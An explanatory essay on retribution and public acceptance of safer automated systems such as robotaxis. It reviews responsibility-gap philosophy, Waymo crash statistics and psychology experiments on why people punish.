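# Public demand for retribution and the acceptance of safer AI

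## The question: fewer deaths, but nobody to punish

Retribution means making a wrongdoer suffer because they deserve it, whatever the consequences. Public demand for it is strong when someone's drunkenness or recklessness kills another person. Automated systems have started to take over work in which people cause such deaths, especially driving, and some do it more safely than people. They still occasionally cause deaths, and there may be nobody who deserves to suffer when they do. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have asked whether having nobody to punish makes the public less willing to accept machines that save lives overall.

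### An example with 100 deaths

Suppose human drivers in some region cause 100 deaths a year. A court can punish the driver in 40 of these cases, for example for driving drunk or racing. It can't in the other 60, because the driver made an ordinary mistake or also died in the crash. Now suppose an automated system could take over all the driving and would cause 50 deaths a year. There would be no driver for a court to punish in any of these cases.

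| | Human drivers | Automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | 100 | 50 |
| Deaths with a driver to punish | 40 | 0 |
| Deaths with no driver to punish | 60 | 50 |

Net harm is the total harm with a technology in use, compared with the total without it. Counted in deaths alone, net harm halves here, while the chances to punish a driver fall from 40 to zero. Would people allow this system on the road? If they refused, would it be because there is no driver to punish, or for another reason, such as distrust of the company or a dislike of giving up control of the car?

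Deaths with no driver to punish also fall, from 60 to 50, although their share of all deaths rises from 60% to 100%. Somebody who simply hates to see a death go unpunished should therefore still prefer the automated system. A retributive objection to it must have another basis, perhaps the loss of the 40 convictions, or the belief that finding a culprit matters more when a machine kills someone than in an ordinary accident.

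An acceptance threshold is how much safer than humans a system must be before people will allow or use it. Researchers have tried to measure it in surveys. If voters in the region held out for a system that caused no more than 20 deaths a year, their threshold would be an 80% reduction. The system that caused 50 deaths a year would stay off the roads, and 50 more people would die each year than if voters had allowed it.

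A punishable agent is a person, firm or other party that a penalty can reach and that people widely see as deserving it. A court can fine almost any company, but a company that people see as blameless does not meet this definition. An automated driving system removes the driver, the most familiar punishable agent in a road death, and it is an open question whether the manufacturer can fill that role. Driving is the clearest case, but the same problem arises in medicine. If a diagnostic program missed half as many cancers as doctors do, some patients would still die of a missed tumour, and there would be no careless doctor to discipline.

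### Cause, blame, compensation and punishment

A drunk driver hits and injures a pedestrian. The driver caused the injury, is to blame for it, owes the pedestrian compensation, and deserves punishment, perhaps jail. Danaher uses this example in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* to point out that these tend to go together when humans cause harm. That is why everyday speech can cover all of them with the word "responsible".

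Causing a harm, being to blame for it and being liable for it are different things. Causing a harm is a matter of fact, and a falling tree can do it. To blame someone is to judge that they had the capacities needed to act well and failed to use them. Liability is the burden that the law then imposes. It is mainly either compensatory, which makes somebody pay the victim back, or punitive, which makes somebody suffer and bear public condemnation for a wrong.

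When an autonomous machine injures someone, there may be nobody to blame. A self-driving car, for example, can cause an injury, but it lacks the moral capacities that blame requires. Its designers have those capacities, but they don't control what the car does, and a system that learns from data may do things they could not reasonably have foreseen. Danaher limits the argument to highly autonomous machines. A remotely piloted drone is only a tool, so its pilot can still be blamed.

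Compensation is easier to arrange than punishment. The law can impose strict liability, which is a duty to pay for harm caused without proof of fault, or it can pay victims out of an insurance fund. But Danaher argues that a person deserves retributive blame only if they intended the harm, were recklessly indifferent to it, or were grossly negligent. Ordinary carelessness does not meet that standard, though it may be enough to lose a lawsuit. A victim's family can therefore receive compensation and still want someone punished when nobody deserves it. Danaher calls this mismatch the retribution gap.

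This is true only if the makers took reasonable care. If a firm knew that its cars failed to see cyclists at night and hid the fact, its managers would be culpable and there would be someone to punish. The 50 deaths in the example are more awkward because they happen even though the makers took reasonable care.

### What punishment is for

Legal theorists usually give punishment several aims. Retribution is the idea that the offender should suffer in proportion to the wrong they did, even if nobody is safer afterwards. Deterrence discourages the offender, and anyone watching, from doing the same. Prevention takes away the means of doing harm again, by locking the offender up or cancelling a licence. Reform tries to change the offender so that they no longer need restraining. Public condemnation declares on behalf of the community that the act was wrong and that the victim mattered.

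One prison sentence for a drunk driver can serve all of these aims at once, which makes it hard to tell which of them the public cares about. Automation separates them. Prevention and reform have a decent engineering substitute. Zipper (2026) reports in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the robotaxi company Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 over cars that kept driving past stopped school buses. A software correction can reach a whole fleet, something no court can do with human drivers. Deterrence can work on the company. But rewriting the software does not satisfy people who want a wrongdoer to get what they deserve.

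### The safety record of driverless cars

The example would matter less if no machine came near to halving the harm. The best evidence that one can comes from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and carries passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. By the end of June 2026 Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its published comparison with human drivers gives these rates per million miles:

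| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage figures for passenger vehicles in the same areas. It leaves out freeways, and Waymo's researchers weight it towards the parts of each city where the company's cars drive most. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, because people fail to report about 32% of them to the police, but make no such correction for serious crashes. Every crash counts regardless of fault, including those in which somebody else ran into a stationary Waymo.

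The injury figure amounts to 841 fewer crashes than the benchmark predicts. In September 2026 Waymo said this meant at least 841 people had escaped injury, assuming each crash would have hurt at least one person. None of those people can know they were spared. The 95% figure is based on much smaller numbers, about three serious crashes where the benchmark predicts about 58.

People may distrust a company's account of its own safety, but outside researchers have reached similar results. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) wrote *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers. Until the rules changed in June 2025, companies had to report even trivial bumps to the federal regulator, whereas many crashes by human drivers go unreported. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers read the reports and counted only incidents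 in which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, a reduction very close to Waymo's own figure.

The advantage varied widely by city. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

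Earlier papers report similar results. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises two by Kusano and colleagues. The first found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Researchers working with the reinsurer Swiss Re used liability claims instead, and Waymo reports that they found 92% fewer bodily injury claims over 25 million miles. Claims may be the better measure for the example, because it concerns deaths that the system causes, and people mostly bring claims against a party they hold at fault.

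Part of the safety gain comes from driverless cars often being empty, as 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample were. Jang found that somebody was hurt in 28% of fairly serious crashes with driverless cars and in 66% of those with human drivers. Among driverless cars with people inside, the figure was 44%. Empty seats thus account for about 42% of the gap in severity, though the injuries avoided this way still count. Empty seats can't account for the whole difference in crash rates, because airbag deployments have fallen about as much as injuries have, and Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board.

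### How much is known about deaths

There is far less evidence on deaths. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the fatal crash rate of American drivers has stayed at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, even 271 million miles would produce only three or four fatal crashes, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo acknowledges this and gives no separate result for deaths.

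Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but this is weak evidence that the fleet is less deadly than human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, counting each vehicle in a crash separately, or about 1.1 times per 50 million miles. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash.

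We also can't infer a similar fall in deaths from the 95% fall in serious crashes. That category combines severe injuries with deaths, and it contains only about three crashes, so two fatal ones would make up most of the total. Zipper counts two fatal crashes in Waymo's first 127 million miles, while American drivers average about 80 million miles per death. Simple division makes Waymo look worse than the average driver, but one crash more or less would change the answer completely, and Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University whom Zipper interviewed, estimates that a clear comparison would need around 2 billion miles. Waymo has driven about a seventh of that. A halving of deaths is therefore an assumption, which the injury record makes plausible but nobody can yet confirm.

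The example also simplifies real traffic, where most serious crashes involving a Waymo still involve a human driver, usually the one who made the mistake. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind, and fault seemed mixed or unclear in only four. One motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it turned into a parking lot, landed in front of another car and died in hospital. In Dallas in August 2026, a car struck a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died too, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). As long as humans share the road, some deaths will leave a human driver for the police to investigate, so the example's figure of zero applies only to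 a region where machines do all the driving.

Crash counts do not capture all of the net harm. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) describes a Waymo that held up an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting until a police officer climbed in and moved the car. Cheap and pleasant robotaxis may also lead people to travel more, which would mean more chances to crash. But with injury crashes 82% rarer per mile, the fleet would need to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes rose overall.

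Public reaction to single crashes has set back driverless cars despite their good average safety record. Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to lower public confidence and shut down programmes. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, and in 2023 a car from the General Motors subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Fear of more crashes would explain that reaction about as well as a wish to see somebody punished.

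## Three accounts of how the wish to punish affects acceptance

A wish to punish could explain the public's reaction to the Uber and Cruise crashes, but other explanations are possible. On what we call the unmet-demand account, people want to punish someone, but a machine leaves them nobody who deserves it, so they turn against the machine. On the displaced-blame account, people nearly always find someone to blame, such as a safety driver or a chief executive, and that person or firm bears the consequences of their anger. On the other-causes account, the wish to punish matters little, and people reject machines because they fear, distrust or can't control them. Each account draws on several writers, most of whom were asking a slightly different question.

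### Unmet demand

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Matthias argued that we can justly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between different actions. This condition is easy to apply to an ordinary machine. The manual describes how the machine will behave, and an operator who follows it takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is at fault unless the candle exploded, in which case the maker is.

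A machine that learns upsets this arrangement, because nobody specified in advance what it would do. Matthias imagines an office lift that adapts to the traffic in the building. One day it keeps an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the lift had changed its own settings after installation. More careful engineering would not have removed the problem, because the lift learns by trial and error and so has to make some errors. Matthias uses "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which nobody controls the machine well enough to answer for what it does.

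Putting a human in charge of every machine would close the gap, but it would often remove the reason for using the machine. Matthias discusses a program that looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. The program would be unnecessary if a pathologist were there to check each diagnosis.

Good statistics do not close the gap either. Matthias writes that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best possible performance, this is no use to someone who wants to know who is responsible for a failure. Similarly, telling a widow that total road deaths have halved does not tell her who is responsible for her husband's death.

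Yet Matthias did not expect people to give up such machines, thinking that most citizens would find it unacceptable to go without the medical diagnosis, traffic control and planetary exploration that depend on them. Society already accepts some losses without holding anyone responsible. If a NASA technician steers a rover into a hole on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay, nobody is at fault and the public bears the cost, though people may be less forgiving when someone dies.

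*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a case in which the lack of a culprit is much harder to accept. An autonomous aircraft bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It does so deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden or because the bombing would frighten other soldiers, and not because it mistook its target or misunderstood its orders. Sparrow asks whom we should try for this attack, since a human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime.

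It is hard to blame the programmers if they warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people. The more it learns from experience, the less they can predict or control it. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Armies would prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, just as an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk of stray shells. But if the aircraft, unlike a shell, really chooses its target, the officer would be punished for a decision they did not make.

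The remaining candidate for punishment is the aircraft itself. Sparrow grants that locking it up, giving its sensors electric shocks or destroying it might satisfy our need for revenge, but he argues that this would be punishment only if the machine suffered in a way that moved us. We would also have to feel that we had wronged it and owed it something if we learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb. A grieving relative who asked whether the machine had suffered enough would not accept a mechanical fault as suffering. Sparrow doubts that machines will ever meet this standard. If they did, they would be moral persons, and an army that sent them to war in place of humans would still be putting persons in danger.

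Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who that is and what their reasons were. There may be individual accidents for which no one can answer, but Sparrow thinks an army should not use a weapon if this is typically true of the deaths it causes. The objection would therefore stand even if the weapon killed fewer civilians than human pilots do.

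This is a moral argument about what armies owe their enemies, not a forecast of public opinion, although Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, later asked people in three countries about a version of the bombing. Many people find autonomous weapons frightening and repugnant, and The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* suggests that one possible reason is the absence of anyone to punish.

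Danaher extends the problem to civilian life with an argument in six steps:

1. When an agent causes a moral harm, people want to blame and punish that agent, or someone who answers for it.
2. Robots will cause more such harms as they take on more work.
3. People will therefore want to punish robots, or the people who make and program them.
4. Neither the robots nor those people will usually deserve it.
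5. If people look for someone who deserves punishment and there is no such person, there is a retribution gap.
6. The spread of robots will therefore create retribution gaps.

Danaher supports the opening premise with evidence that people readily see an agent behind anything that moves by itself. All known societies punish, and in experiments people will give up money to punish someone who breaks a group's rules. They also tend to base the penalty on how wrong the act was and how blameworthy the offender is, rather than on how much future harm the penalty will prevent. Kneer and Christen object that the evidence is more mixed, because much of it supports the view that punishment serves social ends.

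The premise that robots will cause more harm holds even if they are very safe. In the example with 100 deaths, the number caused by machines rises from zero to 50.

The claim that nobody will deserve punishment needs the most defence. Robots lack the capacities that blame requires, and their makers cannot foresee everything the robots will learn to do. Danaher adds that any remaining blame is divided among a large team, so no member's share comes close to matching the gravity of a death. He also answers the objection that releasing any machine that might kill is reckless by pointing out that we do not treat the makers of other useful devices as reckless.

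People might still enjoy punishing the robot. Danaher recalls Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a British sitcom, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. If people came to see robots as persons, they could feel satisfied after taking out their anger on them. But this is more likely with a robot that looks human, and carmakers have little reason to build one. Danaher also worries that companies would encourage people to blame robots so that the companies could avoid blame they deserved.

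A strict retributivist can deny that there is a retribution gap, because nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this and says the problem is the unsatisfied desire to punish. The philosopher Steven Kraaijeveld has replied that people should learn to control that desire. Danaher names three possible consequences. First, people may pick a scapegoat. Second, they may lose trust in a legal system that never seems to punish anyone for these deaths, and some may turn to vigilantism. Third, the lack of culprits may give opponents of retribution a chance to argue that the law should concentrate on reducing harm. If they won that argument, people would probably be more willing to accept safer machines. Danaher does not predict that the public will reject safer machines.

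In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) focus on how people feel once the law has acted, rather than on who deserves punishment. They say there is a "satisfaction gap" when the legal response to harm by AI leaves victims and the public unsatisfied. This gap can arise even when there is someone to punish. People who think that an AI system acted freely and knew what it was doing may want the system itself to suffer, whether or not they are right about it. If a court punished the developer, they would think it had punished the wrong party. Ungless and colleagues cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims cannot simply choose to be satisfied by the punishment of someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering.

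Punishing the system may disappoint people too. They may not see deletion as a harm, and it is hard to decide which copy of a program to blame. But punishment also expresses condemnation, so Ungless and colleagues think that even a penalty the machine can't feel might give victims some relief. They are calling for research, not reporting findings, and they do not claim that a dissatisfied public would reject safer AI.

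To get from these gaps to the rejection of safer AI, we need a longer chain:

1. Harm: a machine kills someone, and the public hears about it.
2. Wish to punish: people want somebody to get what they deserve, and do not feel only grief or fear.
3. No fitting target: they look for a culprit and find nobody who seems to deserve punishment.
4. Dissatisfaction: compensation, an apology and a software correction leave them feeling that justice has not been done.
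5. Lower tolerance: they hold this against the technology and raise their acceptance threshold.
6. Slower adoption: customers stay away, or voters press regulators to keep the machines off the road.

Danaher and Ungless et al. give reasons to believe the chain up to dissatisfaction. The step from dissatisfaction to lower tolerance is much less secure. People who feel that justice has not been done could blame prosecutors or legislators rather than the technology, as in Danaher's worry about the rule of law.

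The account also fits the example's numbers poorly, since machines leave 50 deaths unpunished and human drivers leave 60. It works better if people excuse ordinary human mistakes, which anyone might make, but cannot excuse a machine. In that case the 60 deaths with no driver to punish cause little resentment, the other 40 can end in convictions, and all 50 deaths caused by machines leave people dissatisfied. The news will also name many of those 50 victims, but nobody can name the people who survived because of the machines. If people judge by the cases they hear about, they could become angrier even though fewer people are dying on the roads.

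### Displaced blame

If people can nearly always find somebody to punish, the wish to punish does not lead to dissatisfaction. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes several accidents in which people did find somebody. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology.

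One example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and other readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. It later emerged that managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters, and that workers had been told to cut corners when testing valves.

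Thirty years later, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot had handed control to the pilots, and one of them had pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun to replace the sensors on other planes. Certification rules encourage blaming the pilot, because an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. But people who have spent hours watching a machine are bad at taking over suddenly.

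Much the same happened after the Uber crash in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the braking system that would probably have stopped the car in time. But the safety driver was looking down and may have been streaming a television show. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. So the public had someone to punish for one of the two crashes that set back driverless cars, and confidence still fell. This is hard to explain on the unmet-demand account, unless people thought the driver did not deserve the blame.

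Sometimes the manufacturer is blamed instead of the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame went to the manufacturer and its software. Elish points out that the news broke nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiries had already traced the fault, and that the technicians had almost no way of knowing anything was wrong. Operators are more likely to be blamed when the accident is sudden and public and they could see something was going wrong.

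A robotaxi has no driver, so people must look for someone else to blame, perhaps other drivers. In Google's early tests, human drivers repeatedly rear-ended its cars, and Google blamed the humans. Elish suspects that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected, so that both contributed to the crashes. The same may be true of some recent crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended a Waymo.

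In Elish's examples, the blame is largely misplaced. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, argues that there is usually a human who really is responsible. A self-driving car pursues goals and follows rules, but people choose the goals, watch how the car performs, and can stop or change it. Nyholm compares the car to a child who robs a bank while an adult supervises. The child does most of the work, but the adult is responsible. Unpredictability is no excuse either, because someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that acts at random is responsible for the harm it does.

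Which human is responsible depends on how the system works. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man in the car. Tesla held that its customer is always in control and responsible. Nyholm finds this reasonable when a driver supervises the car and can take over. In the same year a Google test car hit a bus, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. When engineers monitor a car and update it until it drives as they think it should, Nyholm would hold them responsible. The relevant questions are who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who broadly understands how it works. Matthias now also looks to the makers. He said in The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

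The answers to Nyholm's questions may be different people. A passenger tells the car where to go and the company decides how it drives, but the two have no obvious shared plan. Nyholm does not resolve this case, which is the focus of a short reply, *The retribution-gap and responsibility-loci related to robots*. Nyholm also accepts that there would be a real gap if people lost control of a machine and could not stop it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues, as Nyholm does, that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and adds that a gap is not necessarily a problem.

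But someone can be responsible without deserving to suffer. Answering Nyholm's questions could establish that a company must answer for its car, correct the fault and pay the family. If the company took reasonable care, it would still not meet Danaher's standard for retributive blame, though people may still want to punish it. Kneer and Christen distinguish two possible errors. People may blame someone who took every precaution, or they may blame the machine and let off someone who was careless.

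The effect on adoption depends on who takes the blame. If people blame a safety driver or another motorist, the technology seems faultless, and they may accept it more readily than they should. If they blame the manufacturer, the machines may become too risky to sell. Danaher considers a rule that would make the senior managers of a robotics company answer for its robots as military commanders answer for their troops. The rule would encourage caution, and companies would know about it before they entered the business. But it could also be unjust. In 1946 the American authorities executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for crimes by troops with whom he had reportedly lost contact. Danaher also warns that such a rule could slow or block self-driving cars that would reduce road deaths. Safer AI might then arrive late because no company wanted to take the risk, even if the public was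 happy to use it.

### Other causes

The accounts so far assume that people are angry enough to want someone punished, but they may be less angry when a machine causes the harm. Someone who chooses to drink and then drive shows contempt for other people's lives, while a car that misreads a shadow does not. Kneer and Christen cite experiments by Shank and DeSanti in which people judged AI systems less harshly than humans for breaking moral norms, though other researchers have found that people blame machines as much as humans, or more. If people feel little outrage and still refuse a safer machine, something else must be putting them off.

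People may dislike giving up control. A passenger in a robotaxi cannot brake, and a careful driver may not see why beating the average is good enough, since the average includes drunk drivers and racers. In the example, culpable drivers like these cause at least 40 of the 100 deaths. Suppose that careful drivers do nearly all of the driving and cause the other 60. A machine that caused 50 deaths would cause only a sixth fewer than they do. Someone who considers themselves careful could therefore hold out for a much safer machine without thinking about punishment, though they would be overlooking that the machine would also take drunk drivers off the road.

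The risk is also unfamiliar. People know roughly how human drivers go wrong, but a machine may fail in ways no human would, and every car in the fleet may share the same fault. With so little evidence on deaths, it is not unreasonable to want a margin of safety against failures that have not yet appeared.

Distrust can greatly reduce acceptance of a technology even when there is someone to blame. No deaths have been linked directly to the meltdown at Three Mile Island, and the public could be angry with the operators, yet the accident changed the course of nuclear power in the United States. Elish notes that the plant's managers and the nuclear regulator hid the extent of the damage in the following weeks. Fear of radiation and distrust of the people in charge seem to explain the accident's effect better than a frustrated wish to punish.

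In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley disputes a popular slogan from an old IBM presentation: "A computer can never be held accountable." Masley thinks the slogan confuses accountability with social punishment, which is only a clumsy way of getting people to behave better. We can do far more to a computer than to a person, because we can record what it does, take it out of service at once and rewrite it. To show how monstrous the human equivalent would be, Masley imagines a company that performs brain surgery on an employee who gives wrong answers, or kills and replaces 20 million staff because a few of them gave bad advice.

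People shared the slogan widely after a Waymo ran over a cat in San Francisco. Masley estimates that human drivers run over 75 to 150 times as many animals over the same distance, and many of those drivers speed off before anyone can read the number plate. A Waymo is easy to identify, and even minor bad publicity can cost the company a lot of money. A drunk driver who kills someone in Florida can eventually drive again if they had no earlier drink-driving offence.

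This is a good reply to anyone who wants accountability in order to prevent harm. It does not answer someone who wants a wrongdoer to suffer, because Masley treats punishment only as a means. It also does not meet Sparrow's demand that relatives learn the reasons for a death, because as Matthias explains, a neural network does not store what it has learned as facts and rules that an engineer can read. The uproar over a single cat suggests that people can be quite angry with machines, or at least with the companies behind them. Still, if people care mainly about prevention, they should come to trust driverless cars as they learn how closely engineers can monitor and correct these cars.

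### The same accident on each account

Suppose a robotaxi kills a pedestrian at night. Its fleet causes half as many deaths per mile as human drivers, and the manufacturer took reasonable care. An employee was monitoring the car from an office but had no time to intervene. The company compensates the family and corrects the software in every car.

| | Unmet demand | Displaced blame | Other causes |
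|---|---|---|---|
| Whom people want to punish | Someone, but they find nobody who deserves it | The employee, the managers or the company | Often nobody, and they are less angry than they would be with a human driver |
| Reaction to the payment and the correction | They still feel that justice has not been done | They press for criminal charges or heavy damages | Many are content, if they trust the company |
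| Public acceptance | Falls | Changes little | Falls if the error seems strange or the company is secretive |
| What slows adoption | Customers and voters who resent the lack of a culprit | Companies that fear lawsuits and prosecution | Customers and voters who are wary of the cars |
| What would help | Punishing someone who people think deserves it | Protecting careful staff and companies from unfair blame | Openness, experience and more control for passengers |

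The accounts differ on whether people can find a target that satisfies them, whether anger or fear lowers their tolerance more, and whether the public or the companies are delaying adoption. A study could test the accounts by offering people two systems with the same safety record and telling them that an executive can go to prison for deaths caused by only one of them. If the unmet-demand account is right, people should be more willing to accept the system with the punishable executive. If the displaced-blame account is right, acceptance should hardly change, because the executive would mostly take blame that would otherwise fall on someone else. Acceptance should also hardly change if the other-causes account is right, but an emergency stop button or fuller reporting of the company's crashes should make a difference.

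The threat of prison could also lead people to expect the company to be more careful. If acceptance rose, the reason might then be deterrence rather than retribution. The test would therefore work only if people believed that the two systems were equally safe and would stay that way.

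## What people want from punishment: experiments with people and firms

The unmet-demand account assumes that people have a strong retributive motive. If people punish mainly to prevent harm, a software correction could satisfy them, and having nobody to punish would matter little. Psychologists have tried for decades to tell these motives apart in experiments about ordinary criminals and companies. Asking people why they punish works badly because they tend to agree with every reason a researcher offers. Most researchers therefore change the facts of a case and see whether people change the penalty.

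### Sentences for embezzlers and polluters

Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, used this method in three experiments with Princeton University students. Someone who wants to deter crime should give a longer sentence when the crime is hard to detect, to offset the small risk of getting caught, and when the sentence will get a lot of publicity. Neither fact changes what the offender deserves, which depends on how serious the crime was and why the offender committed it.

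In the first experiment, 336 students each read about one crime and recommended a punishment on a seven-point scale of severity. Some read about an embezzler and others about someone who illegally dumped toxic waste to increase profits. In another version, everyone read about an embezzler, who either gave the money to underpaid factory workers or spent it on a lavish lifestyle and gambling debts. The average punishment rose from 4.1 for the less blameworthy offenders to 5.4 for the more blameworthy ones. Making the crime hard to detect, or the sentence widely publicised, raised the average by only about 0.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

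The second experiment, with 329 students, used sharper contrasts and got the same result. The well-meaning embezzler got three to four weeks in jail and the greedy polluter got a year. The researchers then asked 96 of the students to sentence the offender again, once according to desert and once according to deterrence. Their desert sentences averaged 3.7, almost the same as their original 3.8. Their deterrence sentences averaged 4.8 and were higher whether or not the crime was hard to detect, so the students seem to have understood deterrence as a reason to be tougher on everyone.

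The third experiment, with 351 students, suggests that people also value prevention for its own sake. A company had discovered an embezzlement but not the embezzler, and the students rated how much effort it should put into catching the culprit and into preventing similar crimes. They gave prevention 5.5 out of 7 and catching the culprit 4.2. But once they learned that the company had caught the culprit, they based the sentence only on what that person deserved. After an accident with no known culprit, people might therefore care more about prevention than punishment, at least until someone names a suspect.

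All of these offenders meant to do wrong, and people may react differently when nobody meant to. Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson (2000), in *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment*, asked people to sentence offenders who differed in how serious their crime was and how likely they were to reoffend. People based their sentences on the seriousness of the crime rather than the risk of another, except when a brain tumour had caused a violent act. In that case, they wanted to lock the offender up to prevent further harm, not to give them what they deserved.

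Like the person with the tumour, and unlike the embezzler, a faulty machine did not choose to do wrong. If people see it that way, they will want the machine off the road until it is safe, and a convincing repair should satisfy them. The unmet-demand account holds only if people see the machine, or someone responsible for it, as a wrongdoer.

### How firm the preference for desert is

Carlsmith (2006), in *The roles of retribution and utility in determining punishment*, studied what people want to know before they pass sentence. According to Jarrett (2006), in *An eye for an eye…*, 42 students had five chances to request information about a crime. They could ask about the harm and the offender's intent, which bear on retribution, the risk of reoffending, or publicity, which bears on deterrence. Danaher reports in a blog review, *Are we innate retributivists?* (Philosophical Disquisitions,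 2014), that 97% asked for information about retribution on the first choice, 64% on the second and 57% on the third. Information about retribution also made people more confident in their sentences.

Danaher points out that most of this research used American students, and that the United States may be an unusually punitive country. But Keller, Oswald, Stucki and colleagues (2010), in *A Closer Look at an Eye for an Eye*, repeated the information experiment online with three small samples in Western Europe. They made the test harder, which changed the pattern of answers a good deal, but retribution was still the most important motive in all three samples.

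The preference also depends on what people have just read. *Is It All About Retribution?* (Twardawski, Tang and Hilbig, 2020) reports two experiments, with 291 and 366 participants, that used three accounts of a burglary. The accounts shared the same basic facts, but each emphasised either the crime, the burglar, who had committed only minor crimes before, or the worried neighbourhood. People who read more about the crime leaned towards retribution, those who read more about the burglar towards stopping him from reoffending, and those who read more about the neighbourhood towards discouraging other burglars.

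News reports of a robotaxi death usually focus on the crash and the victim, the emphasis most likely to make readers want retribution. Reports that gave as much space to the fleet's record might lead readers to think more about prevention. People may also support a safety policy in general but drop it when they read about a particular death, which can work against safer machines. Carlsmith (2008), in *On Justifying Punishment*, found something similar in two nationally representative samples. People supported laws designed to deter crime when he described them in the abstract, but rejected their consequences.

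### Punishment that the offender never discovers

People pay nothing when they give hypothetical sentences. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) tested whether people would spend their own money on punishment that could not deter. The game had three players: a punisher, a bystander and a trustee. The punisher and the bystander could each give the trustee five Swiss francs, which the experimenters multiplied. The trustee then returned half of the money, a quarter of it or nothing. The punisher then received another five francs and could spend them to reduce the trustee's earnings by two francs for every franc spent.

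In the open version of the game, the trustee received a message about any punishment. In the hidden version, the trustee never found out, and could not work it out from the final payment because they did not know how much money they had originally received. The trustee therefore lost money from a hidden punishment but could not learn anything from it. The researchers tested the punishers to make sure they understood this.

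The 111 punishers, all men, each played 54 games, and the researchers paid them for one chosen at random. They spent money on hidden punishment, and they spent more to punish trustees who had returned nothing than those who had been fair. They also punished on behalf of a cheated bystander, though less often and less heavily than when they had lost their own money. They punished more often and more severely when the punishment was open than when it was hidden, so they wanted to send a message as well as inflict a loss.

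On a five-point scale, the punishers rated deterrence at 3.06 as a reason for their choices and retribution at 1.75. But how much they said they cared about retribution was unrelated to how much they spent on hidden punishment. So if few people mention punishment when a survey asks why they object to driverless cars, that is weak evidence that they don't care about it.

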